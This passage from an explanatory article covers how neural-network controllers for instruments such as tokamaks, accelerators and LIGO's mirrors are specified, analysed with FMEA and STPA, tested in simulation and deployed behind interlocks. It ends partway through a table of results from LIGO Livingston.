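# Verifying learned controllers in scientific and industrial instruments, and how they fail

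## What is a learned controller, and what does safety mean for an instrument?

A controller repeatedly reads measurements from a machine and sends commands back to keep the machine doing what its operators want. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands comes from training. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets. Researchers have used such networks to control mirrors in a gravitational-wave detector, magnetic coils in tokamaks (ring-shaped fusion machines) and beams in particle accelerators, mostly in experiments that lasted minutes or hours.

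### Feedback control in a water bath

Take a laboratory water bath that must stay at 30 °C in a room at 20 °C. A thermometer reads the water, a small computer compares the reading with 30, and an element under the bath heats or cools. Engineers call the bath the plant, their word for whatever physical system is under control. Its state x is everything about it now that affects what happens next, which here means the water temperature. The thermometer delivers the measurement y, the computer issues the command u (heating power, negative for cooling), and the target of 30 °C is the reference value r. Three equations describe the arrangement:

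x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = h(x(t))

u(t) = policy(r(t), y(t))

The function f describes the physics, giving the state one time step later. The function h gives what the sensors report, which in a large machine is much less than the full state. The policy is the controller. The plant and controller form a closed loop, with each one's output feeding the other. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European particle-physics laboratory, uses nearly this notation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) adds a disturbance to f, such as someone opening a window, and noise to h.

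Suppose now that each minute the bath loses 1% of its excess over room temperature, and that each unit of heating power adds 0.1 °C:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01 (20 − x(t)) + 0.1 u(t)

The simplest policy is u = K (r − y), where K is the gain. With K = 1 the water settles at 29.1 °C, slightly below the target, because the element only heats while some error remains. With K = 10 it settles at 29.9 °C and gets there much faster, if the element is powerful enough.

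The higher gain also brings the loop closer to instability. With an element twice as strong and K still at 10, every correction overshoots. Each minute multiplies the water's distance from its settling point by −1.01, so the temperature swings back and forth by a growing amount until the element reaches its power limit. A loop's gain margin is the factor by which the amplification around it can rise before it becomes unstable. For the original loop, that factor is 1.99.

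Delay can also make the loop unstable. If the thermometer reading arrives one minute late, the bath with K = 10 oscillates indefinitely, with a period of about six minutes. Engineers express the tolerance for delay as an angle, because a delay shifts a sine wave by a fraction of its cycle. This angle, the phase margin, is the extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where a signal travels once around the loop and returns at unchanged strength. For K = 10 it is about 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, which is one minute of the six-minute period. The bath with K = 1 has a gain margin of 19.9 and a phase margin of 93 degrees, so it is very hard to destabilize, but it responds slowly. A common rule of thumb is to have a gain margin of at least two and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees.

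### Where networks come in

Fink and colleagues separate three roles for a network in a control system. In model learning, the network approximates f to predict the plant's behavior. In closed-loop control, it replaces the policy and computes commands from the reference value and the measurements. In parameter estimation, it infers a quantity from signal data, as in a CERN study of radiation monitors. A bad model or estimate does harm indirectly, through the controller or person that relies on it. Closed-loop control is the only role in which the network's output goes to the machine as a command. CERN has tried this role for cooling towers and for steering beam lines.

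Engineers usually obtain such a controller in one of two ways. One is to copy an expert, which in industrial settings is often model predictive control. For the bath, this method would use a model of the water to predict each minute how different heating plans would play out over the next hour, choose the best plan that stays within the limits, apply its first minute and start again. The repeated optimisation can be too slow for a fast machine or a small computer, so engineers run it offline for many situations, record pairs of state and command, and fit a network to the pairs. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the copy is often much faster and takes the same time at every step. They add that few of these copies have run on hardware, with examples in power electronics, robotics and automotive control units.

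The network never copies the controller exactly. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error using the network's Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the output cannot change much between neighbouring training examples, neither can the error, so the designer can use the bound to work out how close together the examples must be. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated pendulum.

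Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer writes a reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm tries out commands and adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected value of

reward(0) + γ reward(1) + γ² reward(2) + …

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the bath the reward might fall with the distance from 30 °C and with the electricity used. Schoellig and colleagues show the method on a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, with three possible commands: push left, push right, do nothing. The trained policy succeeded. During training, though, performance was erratic and sometimes got worse, partly because the algorithm picks some commands at random in order to explore.

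Few operators would accept random commands on an expensive magnet, and the method needs a great deal of data, so training commonly takes place in a simulator. Engineers call the difference between the simulator and the real plant the simulation gap. A frequent remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of plants. This reduces performance somewhat, and as Schoellig and colleagues point out, the loss is hard to predict.

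### What engineers gain and what they give up

Speed is one attraction of learned controllers. Another is their use on nonlinear plants, where doubling the command does not double the effect and a controller tuned at one operating point may do badly at the next. Reinforcement learning has made progress on plants with many variables and abrupt changes in behaviour, such as walking robots. The designer can also base the reward on any goal that a computer can score, including goals that classical design cannot state directly, such as reaching 30 °C quickly, on little power, with almost no vibration from the pump.

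The drawback is a loss of guarantees. The two margins depend on linearity. In the bath, twice the error produces twice the command, so one calculation covers every temperature. A network lacks this property. An engineer can approximate the network with a straight line around one operating point and compute margins there, but they hold only for small deviations from that point.

Classical methods also offer proofs as part of the design. Fink and colleagues write that model-based control achieves its guarantees "by construction", whereas networks can respond unpredictably to tiny changes in their inputs. This slightly overstates the classical guarantee. As Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, model predictive control can guarantee that constraints hold for a particular model of the plant. If the model is wrong,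 the guarantee may fail, but engineers still have a specific claim and assumption to check. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a plant model has no built-in guarantees. A reward can discourage overheating, for example, but the method does not rule it out.

Alsmeier and colleagues discuss how a network can still inherit stability from a robust predictive controller if it copies that controller closely enough.

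### Three kinds of harm

Fink and colleagues distinguish a functional requirement (the temperature should settle around 30 °C) from a safety requirement (it must never exceed 60 °C). Defining a safety requirement begins with listing the harms to prevent. For a scientific instrument, these are injury to people, damage to equipment, and corrupted or lost measurements. In the bath, water at 60 °C scalds a hand, a heating element that runs dry burns out, and a slow oscillation of 0.2 °C spoils a chemistry experiment even though every reading looks normal.

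Accelerator engineers have worked out the first two in detail. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection*, lists people, the environment and equipment as the things to protect, and defines risk as consequences times probability. Consequences may be repair costs, days of lost operation or radiation dose to staff, and probability is the number of failures per year. He estimates that the power supply of certain bending magnets at the European Spallation Source, a Swedish neutron facility, fails about 0.1 times a year. If the beam then strayed and caused damage that took a hundred days to repair (an invented figure), the risk would be ten days of repairs a year.

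The Large Hadron Collider can seriously damage its own equipment. By Schmidt's figures, its beam is designed to store 362 megajoules, the energy of 90 kg of TNT, and can release it in about ten microseconds. About 5% of one of the beam's 2,808 bunches could damage a superconducting coil. Damage can also happen without a beam. In 2008, a faulty connection between magnets opened during tests, and 53 magnets needed repair.

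An instrument can lose operating time without being damaged. A beam loss far too weak to break anything can still make a superconducting magnet quench, meaning it warms up and stops superconducting, which halts the experiment for anywhere from ten minutes to many hours. Corrupted data can be worse than lost data because staff may not notice it, as they would a halted experiment. A controller that adds its own faint motion to a signal may leave a false result in the record.

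### Layers of protection

No serious machine relies on its controller alone. *An Overview of the ITER Interlock and Safety Systems* (Scibile, Journeaux and colleagues, 2009) describes the layers of protection for ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The bath could have the same layers on a smaller scale.

| Layer | Task | In the water bath | At ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Hold the reference value | The policy sets the heating power | Plant control systems |
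| Supervisory limits | Keep each system within its own range | Software caps the power and blocks any target above 40 °C | Limits and controlled shutdowns within the plant control systems |
| Interlock | Stop the machine before damage | A separate switch cuts the power if the element overheats | Interlock systems |
| Safety system | Protect people and the environment | A thermal fuse disconnects the mains before the water reaches 60 °C | Safety systems |

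The supervisory limits stay in force regardless of what command arrives from outside. They cannot catch a dangerous combination of systems that are each within their own limits, so ITER has a central interlock for those cases. Designers of newer machines have kept the same division. For example, Cappelli (2025) describes separate systems for control, machine protection and safety at IFMIF-DONES, a planned facility for testing fusion materials.

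Because protection is layered, a network can run part of a dangerous machine without being its safety function. Engineers design the interlock on the assumption that the controller may fail in any way. According to CERN slides from 2016, the aim for ITER is that no failure of the conventional controls can seriously damage the machine. If the interlock achieves that, the case for protection still holds when a network replaces a classical controller, because it never depended on the controller. Requirements are stricter for the protective layer itself, and Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for that purpose.

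Much depends on whether the layers are separate. E2G's *Engineering 101*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, gives the usual reason, which is that a shared sensor or valve can disable both layers at once. ITER's *Architecture* page says that the interlock and safety systems are fully independent of the control system. In the 2009 design, however, the safety systems had their own signals, but the interlocks' signals were separate from the control system's only in some cases, depending on how reliable the function had to be. A network that reads the same faulty sensor as the interlock would have no effective guard.

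The accident rate also depends on how often an interlock is needed. Suppose one fails once in a thousand demands. If a controller causes one demand a year, an accident happens about once in a thousand years, but if a learned controller causes one a week, an accident happens about every nineteen years. Each successful trip also interrupts operation. Interlocks do little to prevent the third harm, because a controller can ruin a measurement without approaching any limit for damage or injury.

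### Verification, validation, certification and monitoring

Verification establishes that a system meets a written specification, ideally by proof. Validation tests whether the finished system does its job in realistic conditions. Certification is an authorized body's formal decision that the evidence satisfies a standard. Monitoring checks the system while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a response when a stated property fails.

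A specification commonly has two parts, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes as an assumption and a guarantee. For the bath, the assumption is that the room stays between 15 and 25 °C and the thermometer is right to within half a degree, and the guarantee is that the water never exceeds 60 °C. If the thermometer breaks, the proof no longer applies.

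Verification can also cover either the network alone or the whole loop in which the network acts on a physical plant, as Tran and Xiang (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. The requirement "Whenever the reading is above 55 °C, the command is zero heating" concerns only the network, and an engineer can check it without knowing anything about water. "The water never exceeds 60 °C" concerns the loop. The bath can satisfy the first requirement and violate the second if the heating element is still hot enough when the power goes off to heat the water past 60 °C.

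## How do learned controllers fail, and how are failures analysed in advance?

A learned controller can fail even when its weights are intact and the computer evaluates the network correctly, because the resulting command is wrong for the machine. Many such failures originate in training. Others arise from signals in the control loop during operation, and a few cause damage while the loop appears stable.

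### Failures that begin in training

A reward covers only what its designer wrote into it. If the reward for the water bath depends on temperature alone, a policy that wears out the heating element in a month can score as well as one that doesn't. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, report a similar omission in a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In still air the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test runs, but it flew closer than 0.25 metres in runs that counted as successes. In response, the team changed the reward to penalise flying too close.

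The simulation gap causes failures that further testing in the same simulator cannot reveal. For example, the bath controller with K = 10 will pass its tests in a simulator that leaves out a one-minute delay in the heating element, but the real bath will oscillate. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar problem with an autonomous arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, including some on contact location and force, and checked the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the hardware's limits.

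Distribution shift occurs when a controller receives inputs unlike those in its training. The network still returns a command, but no training example constrained it. For example, a drone's training included too little wind, and its success rate at avoiding a tree fell from 100% in still air to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

Sensor drift can cause the same problem slowly. If the bath's thermometer drifts until it reads half a degree low, the loop with K = 10 warms the water to 30.4 °C while the display still shows 29.9. A classical controller makes this error too. A network with many sensor inputs has a further difficulty, because drift in one sensor produces combinations of readings that never occurred in training. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies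 drift in a control system with learned components for EBR-II, an experimental nuclear reactor. Its case study traces the effect of drift in a coolant temperature reading on a learned model's prediction of the temperature at the centre of the fuel.

### Failures in the signals around the loop

Small input changes can flip a network's decision. Researchers often study these changes as attacks, but Fink and colleagues point out that sensor noise, disturbances and modelling errors can also cause them. Suppose the bath's trained policy orders full heating (u = 5) below 30 °C and full cooling (u = −5) otherwise. Readings of 29.99 and 30.01 °C produce opposite commands. Apart from the effect of noise, the water stays between 29.4 and 30.4 °C once it is near the target, so the policy might pass a test that checks only temperature. But the element switches between heating and cooling in most minutes,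 which shortens its life.

A network with a smooth output can also make the loop oscillate. A network trained to copy the low-gain K = 1 controller may match it at every training example and still be steep enough between two of them to exceed the loop's gain margin. If the temperature at which the water would settle lies in that steep stretch, the temperature will swing back and forth across it. On a fast instrument, this oscillation can produce a high-frequency command that shakes a mount or heats an amplifier.

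Switching between controllers can also cause failures. Many machines use one controller for start-up and another for fine control. The bath needs u = 1 to hold 30 °C against the cooler room. If the start-up controller has settled at 1 and the network takes over with 3, the water warms by 0.2 °C in the first minute. If the switch is set at a single temperature, control can also pass back and forth as the reading wavers, so engineers usually set two thresholds some distance apart. Even two controllers that are each stable can form an unstable loop if the switches come at the wrong moments.

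Late commands and rounded weights can cause any of these signal failures, since both change the loop that the engineer tested.

### Damage behind a stable loop

A controller acts on its sensor's errors as well as on real changes. If n(t) is the thermometer's error, the equation for the bath with K = 10 simplifies to

x(t+1) = 30.2 − 0.01 x(t) − n(t)

The loop therefore changes the water temperature by the full amount of each minute's error, in the opposite direction. Random errors of typically 0.2 °C make the water fluctuate by about 0.2 °C, compared with about 0.04 °C when K = 1. Both loops are stable and far from any safety limit, but a temperature-sensitive experiment would give noisier results in the first bath. If a network controlled the bath, an engineer would have to look for this effect in the experiment's data, for instance by comparing recordings made with the network on and off.

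Operators may also lose the ability to take over. A person needs about a second to react to an alarm, and longer to work out what is wrong, so manual control is a realistic fallback only on a slow plant such as the bath, where operators have minutes to respond. They cannot step in when a magnet or mirror goes unstable in milliseconds. Even on a slow plant, staff who have not run it by hand for a year will be out of practice, and the network may have brought it to an operating point that the manual procedure does not cover. They also cannot tell from the network's weights why it issued its last command.

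### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing what can go wrong before it does. It has a long record in high-consequence projects, among them the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). A team of experts usually carries it out during design and records the results in a table, for which *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) cites the international standard IEC 60812. The work goes roughly as follows:

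1. List the parts of the system, or the steps of a process, and the function of each.
2. For each function, list the ways it can go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Trace each failure mode to its causes and to its effect on the whole system.
4. Rate its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.
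5. Change the design where the number is high, then rate it again.

In this constructed example, a laser diode shines through a sample of air to measure methane. The diode's wavelength shifts by about 0.1 nanometres per degree, so a network keeps the diode at 25 °C. Ten times a second, the network sets the current through a thermoelectric cooler, a plate that heats or cools depending on the current's direction. A simple classical controller handles start-up, and a separate switch cuts all power at 45 °C.

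| Failure | Cause | Effect | How staff detect it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diode sits 0.05 °C too warm while the reading is on target | Temperature sensor drifts | Wavelength shifts and the methane figure is wrong | Weekly measurement of a reference gas | Recalibration; no safety limit applies |
| Cooler current ripples several times a second | Reward depended only on temperature | Ripple leaks into the light detector and looks like a signal | Compare data with the network on and off | Cap on how fast the current may change |
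| Network heats a diode that is already hot | Room is warmer than any in training | Diode burns out | Compare room temperature with the training range | Switch cuts the power at 45 °C |
| Temperature jumps when the network takes over | Start-up controller and network give different currents | Several minutes of unusable data | Log every change of controller | Gradual blend from one current to the other |
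| Current stays at its last value | Computer stalls | Temperature wanders; diode may overheat | Timer raises an alarm after half a second without a command | Classical controller takes over; power switch |
| Nobody can restart the laser without the network | Staff no longer practise manual start-up | Hours of lost measurements | Regular drills | Classical controller as a fallback |

Suppose the team rates the drifting sensor 6 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 216. An overheated diode is more severe (8), but the team considers it rarer (3) and easy to notice (2), so its number is 48. The team therefore addresses the hard-to-notice measurement error before the overheated diode. This ranking is useful for scientific instruments because failures that damage hardware otherwise tend to dominate the discussion.

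### Why a network strains the method

The occurrence rating is easiest to justify for hardware, because a manufacturer can run a thousand thermoelectric coolers until they wear out and publish the mean time between failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contrasts these random failures with the systematic failures of software, which come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A network with fixed weights does not wear out, but if it gives the wrong current for a certain set of readings, it will do so every time those readings appear, and nobody knows in advance how many such sets there are. Adding a second copy of the network, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, would not help because both copies would make the same mistake.

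The 2026 paper also calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and places the analysis of system behaviour outside the scope of techniques such as FMEA. That is a narrow view of FMEA. In NASA's version for software, engineers assume that a component operates incorrectly and trace the consequences upward through the system. They don't need a failure rate to do this. For example, they can ask what happens if the network orders full heating, and check that the power switch would stop it.

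*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) also defends a limited use of probability. It accepts that learned components fail systematically and that safety standards set no numerical failure targets for software. But standards do set such targets for a whole protective function, and hidden design faults contribute to that function's total failure rate. An engineer can therefore estimate how often a fault will be triggered in operation, even though the fault is permanent. If one situation in a million triggers a wrong current, and the laser's network issues ten commands a second, errors will occur about every 28 hours on average.

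That estimate holds only if the test situations match those in operation. In a closed loop the match is doubtful, because one wrong command changes the plant's state and may lead to another bad input. A new room, a new sensor or retraining can also change the rate suddenly. An occurrence rating therefore applies to the network and its surroundings together, and the team should write down the conditions it assumed.

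*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the road-vehicle safety standard, questions whether learned components need special treatment. It grants that some of their faults are new, such as a bad training set, but argues that the resulting failure is the familiar one of an incorrect output for some input. This is correct, but for the laser, "incorrect current" would group the drifting sensor, the ripple and the hot room together, although each needs a different safeguard. The team therefore has to divide that failure into cases an engineer can act on. Because the network has no internal parts with separate functions, the team has to divide the failure by operating conditions.

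### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins from the control loop and does not require that anything has failed. Nancy Leveson developed it, and the standard guide is the one by Leveson and Thomas (2018), the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who or what sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The next step is to go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four kinds of unsafe control action, which for the constructed laser could look like this:

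- Missing: the network orders no cooling although the diode is heating up.
- Wrong: the network orders heating when the diode is already at its upper limit.
- Mistimed: cooling starts several seconds after the diode switches on, when it has already overheated.
- Wrong duration: cooling continues after the diode switches off, until moisture from the air condenses on it.

In the last step, the analyst looks for what could cause each unsafe action. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) groups these causes by where they arise in the control loop: delayed or missing feedback, an inaccurate sensor, a faulty actuator, a disturbance outside the expected range, conflicting commands from another controller, or an incorrect process model, which is the controller's internal picture of the plant. In the condensation example, the process model may be incorrect because a designer assumed that the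 diode always gives off heat, which is not true when it is off.

The cooler, the sensor and the network all work correctly in that example. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop operates properly, if the environment and the state of the system are unfavourable. An FMEA team might think of condensation, but a part-by-part list would not lead them to it directly. Teikari, who reviewed both methods for nuclear instrumentation and control in 2014, reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional analyses had ignored.

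STPA does not estimate likelihoods, however. It produces a list of constraints, such as "stop cooling within one second of switching the diode off", without indicating which to address first. FMEA ranks failures, though the ranking is unreliable where a network is involved, and it covers ordinary component failures thoroughly. For an instrument with a learned controller, it makes sense to use STPA on the control loop and FMEA on the sensors, actuators, computer and power supplies.

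Networks are also hard to analyse with STPA, because the analyst cannot read a network's process model and one set of weights may handle what would be several separate controllers in a classical design. In their drone study, Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divided the mission, rather than the controller, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They listed the four kinds of unsafe action for obstacle avoidance, then searched for causes by experiment, changing the wind and the number of trees. With three trees in still air, the success rate was 90%. The team attributed the failures mainly to steering too strongly or too weakly.

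They concluded from these tests that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems generous, because the drone still failed once in twenty attempts at that wind speed and had broken its separation limit even in still air. The study took place entirely in simulation. The team also added wind to the training programme, but left the results of the retraining to future work.

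### Faults in the making of a controller

Other analyses examine the process that produces the network. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the FMEA table to eleven steps of building a learned model, from requesting data to reviewing feedback after release. Most of its authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. The table pairs each failure with a known remedy. For example, data may arrive so late that the season has changed, or readings from different sensors may not line up in time. The laser's network might then learn only from winter data, or pair each temperature with the wrong current. This approach partly avoids the problem of the missing failure rate, because a team can count how often its own data collection goes wrong.

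In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added a separate step for defining the reward, which the first version lacked, and a preliminary step for problem definition and system-level hazards. They also wrote new criteria for the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. They illustrate the additions with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. They describe the method as proven, although this is the developers' own assessment.

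Fault taxonomies, which classify mistakes that programmers have made, could supply rows for such tables. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) set out eleven categories specific to reinforcement learning. *muPRL* (2024), drawing on posts by developers, kept five of them and renamed a sixth, which concerns how quickly the algorithm stops trying random commands. If it stops too soon, the policy may never discover a better way to run the plant. The five omitted categories included general coding errors and faults for which the posts gave no evidence, so their omission does not mean they are harmless.

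*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) measured how well common checks catch mistakes of this sort. During training, one program runs the simulator and another updates the policy. Gou and Lu corrupted the data passing between them on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum and pushing an object with a robot arm. They replaced values with zeros, repeated old values, rounded numbers or skipped steps, and none of these changes raised an error message.

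People usually take a rising score as evidence that training has worked. When up to 10% of the values were wrong, checking the score against a pass mark caught at most one faulty run in ten. When every value was wrong, it caught only 33 to 48% of faulty runs, depending on the task. Gou and Lu then had both programs record every step and compared the records. On the three tasks they tried, the comparison found the fault in all 585 faulty runs and raised no false alarms. On the pendulum, it added about 3% to training time.

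Gou and Lu define this type of fault as a difference between the two records, which makes a perfect detection rate less remarkable. The comparison would miss a simulator that was wrong from the start, or a real sensor that had drifted. Most of the faulty runs that passed the score checks produced policies about as good as normal ones. Often the fault damaged the training record instead. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero, the pendulum's log showed the best possible score, while the policies' true scores lay between −1,196 and −1,639. An engineer who chose a controller from that log would have picked one that could not do the job.

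### Do these methods find what ordinary review misses?

No study found so far measures whether FMEA or STPA reveals failures in a learned controller that standard evaluation would miss. Senczyszyn and colleagues say only that their method can reveal scenarios that standard evaluation might miss, and they did not have a second team review the same drone in the ordinary way. A simple wind test might well have exposed the same weakness. Gou and Lu compared checks on the same faults, but their checks were automatic comparisons of data, and they had planted the faults themselves.

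In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) identified 13 realistic faults in a conventional e-bike, simulated each one and compared the effects with what the engineers had expected. For five of the 13, the simulated effect did not match the expectation. Those engineers could inspect the system's design. With a network they would have less to base their expectations on, so a team that fills in the "effect" column from judgement alone should expect to get some of it wrong, and should simulate each fault where it can.

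## How is a learned controller tested before it takes over an instrument?

In 2024, a neural network took over one of the control loops that keep the mirrors pointing correctly at LIGO Livingston, a gravitational-wave observatory in Louisiana. A team from Google DeepMind, Caltech and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute had trained it entirely in simulation. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team prepared the network and what happened when it ran.

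### The mirror loop

LIGO splits a laser beam between two arms, each 4 kilometres long, and detects gravitational waves through tiny changes in the arms' lengths. Even the strongest waves appear as mirror movements of only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while the movements from tides and ground vibration are roughly 13 orders of magnitude larger. Each mirror hangs at the bottom of a chain of four pendulums, which filters out most ground vibration above 10 Hz (cycles per second). The pendulums don't filter enough vibration below about 3 Hz, so electromagnets twist the stage above the mirror to keep the mirror aligned.

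The laser makes this harder. The light in each arm carries about 300 kilowatts and pushes on a mirror with roughly the weight of 0.2 grams. If the beam lands a distance y from the mirror's centre, it also twists the mirror, with a torque of

τ = 2 P y / c

where P is the power of the light and c its speed. A twisted mirror moves the beam on the mirror at the far end of the arm, which then twists as well, so the mirrors tilt together in a few fixed patterns. One pattern, called common hard pitch, is unstable at about 2.3 Hz and grows unless a controller counteracts it. Buchli and colleagues consider its loop the most difficult in the alignment system.

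The controller also adds noise. The angle sensors follow the mirrors' real motion well up to a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 Hz their own noise is orders of magnitude larger than that motion. The controller passes some of this noise on to the electromagnets, just as the water-bath controller turned thermometer errors into real temperature changes. A tilt of θ radians then changes the measured length by

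ΔL = y θ

If the beam is 1 millimetre off centre, a tilt of 10⁻¹⁶ radians looks like a length change of 10⁻¹⁹ metres, about what a strong gravitational wave would cause. Astronomers care about the 10–30 Hz band because it contains signals from medium-sized black holes and early warnings of neutron-star collisions.

LIGO's existing controller is a linear filter that engineers designed by hand and improved over more than a decade. It has to act strongly below 3 Hz and almost not at all above 10 Hz, so its gain must fall by more than 200 decibels (dB), a factor of ten billion, for each tenfold rise in frequency. A steeper filter adds more lag, which reduces the phase margin. That margin is already only about 15 to 20 degrees, compared with the usual 30 to 60, and 15 degrees at 3 Hz is a delay of 14 milliseconds. The gain margin is 6 dB, a factor of two, which is the usual minimum. Engineers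 therefore had little room to make the filter steeper without risking the loop's stability.

### Training on a measured model

The team needed a simulator that matched the real mirrors. To build it, they fed random noise to the electromagnets and recorded the response, keeping the old controller running because the mirrors are unstable without it. Weak noise takes a long time to give a precise measurement, but strong noise can distort the result or knock the laser out of resonance with the arms. Restoring that resonance, which the observatory's staff call lock, takes 30 to 90 minutes.

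The team used these measurements to build a linear model with one input, the command, and one output, the measured pitch error. Two sources of random noise drove the model, one for ground motion and one for the sensor. Both were Gaussian, meaning their values followed a bell curve with very few extremes. The team left out a delay of about 1 millisecond because it was too short to matter. They also left out the upper stages of the suspension, which take over the slowest corrections at the real observatory, so the model is inaccurate below about 0.1 Hz.

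The real instrument also changes over time. Each mirror absorbs about a millionth of the laser power, and over a few hours this heat changes the mirror's curvature, which changes the strength of the instability. The team used domain randomisation in training to cover such changes. For each simulated run of 1,024 seconds, they drew the frequency of the unstable resonance from 0.8 to 1.2 times its nominal value and the noise level from one to five times a baseline, then kept both fixed for the run.

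The network the team used in December 2024 takes as input the last 256 errors and its own past commands, about one second of history, and issues a new command 256 times a second. It has no memory beyond that window. The team preferred this design partly because a network with long-term memory might learn quirks of the simulator that the observatory does not share. The team trained the network on data from fifty copies of the simulator.

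### Rewards for separate frequency bands

A reward usually scores what happens at each moment, such as the current error. The LIGO requirements concern frequencies: strong control below 3 Hz and a quiet command between 10 and 30 Hz. Buchli and colleagues therefore passed the signals through filters, each of which lets through one range of frequencies, and scored what came out. For the December network they used four:

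- the pitch error below 3 Hz, to keep the mirrors aligned;
- the command between 8 and 20 Hz, to limit noise in the lower part of the observing band;
- the command between 20 and 30 Hz, with a stricter limit because the pendulums' response falls off with frequency;
- the command above 30 Hz, with a looser limit.

The sensors cannot measure the mirror's own motion in the observing band, so the researchers scored the controller's command there instead. This works because they know how the suspension turns commands into motion.

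Each filter's output v becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k))

The designer chooses a "good" level and a "bad" level of v. Between them, k falls linearly from ln 19 to −ln 19, which gives a score of 0.95 at the good level and 0.05 at the bad one. For the pitch error, the levels were 20 and 300 counts (the digital unit of LIGO's control system) at baseline noise, so an error of 160 counts scored 0.5.

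The reward is the product of the four scores. If all four are 0.95, the reward is 0.81. If one drops to 0.05, the reward falls to 0.04, although the average of the scores is still 0.73. Buchli and colleagues compare this to a soft logical AND, since a policy earns a high reward only when it meets every requirement. If the reward were an average, a policy could make up for noisy commands by aligning the mirrors very well.

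With only the error and observing-band scores, networks performed very well in the observing band but sometimes put extra energy into the command at higher frequencies, where the reward did not penalise it. The team found this in simulation and added the fourth filter to penalise it.

### From simulator to observatory

After training, the release went through these steps:

1. Freeze the policy. During training, the network produced an average command and a spread, and the computer drew the actual command at random from that range. For release the team kept only the average, so that the same readings always give the same command, and allowed no further learning.
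2. Test it in simulation under harsher conditions. The team raised the ground noise to as much as ten times the baseline, shifted the resonances by up to 20%, added sudden steps, impulses and short oscillating bursts, and delayed the signals by up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds.
3. Check the noise figures and inspect the spectra by eye. A graph of signal strength against frequency can reveal a narrow peak that hardly affects the total score.
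4. Convert the network to C code. The code had to finish each calculation on time and run inside the operating system's core, where a crash could stop the machine. Andric (2025), in *Deep Loop Shaping*, a set of slides by a member of the team, reports no crashes.
5. Limit the output. The network's last step squeezes every command into the range from −2,700 to 2,700 counts. According to Andric, the observatory's usual limits on controller output also applied.
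6. Give the network sole authority over the loop. The old controller ran before and after each test for comparison, but not during it.

The team also did a trial run on a smaller machine, Caltech's 40-metre prototype interferometer, where a failure would do little harm. A network controlled the angles of three mirrors there, which let the team check the code and the move from simulation to hardware. Andric lists rougher tests, apparently on the same prototype, in which people switched sensors and an actuator off and on, halved the light power, banged on the vacuum chamber and turned on the linear controller alongside the network. He reports that the control was robust in all of them.

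Buchli and colleagues used simulated tests to assess robustness because, as they acknowledge, their method has no mathematical predictor of it, such as the gain and phase margins of a linear controller. The tests raised noise to ten times the baseline, compared with five times in training, but shifted the unstable resonance by the same 20% as in training. The team published the ranges without a pass mark for each test, so an outside engineer cannot tell how close the network came to failing.

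### What happened at Livingston

The team tested an earlier network on 26 April and 8 August 2024, for a total of well over an hour. The improved December network then ran for more than ten minutes on 5 December 2024. Buchli and colleagues published these averages (root mean square) for the two runs they plotted in detail, all in counts:

| Run | Length plotted | Command noise at 10–30 Hz, old controller | Same, network | Pitch error, old controller | Same, network |
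|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | 55 minutes | 0.68 | 0.16 | 11.3 | 33.5 |
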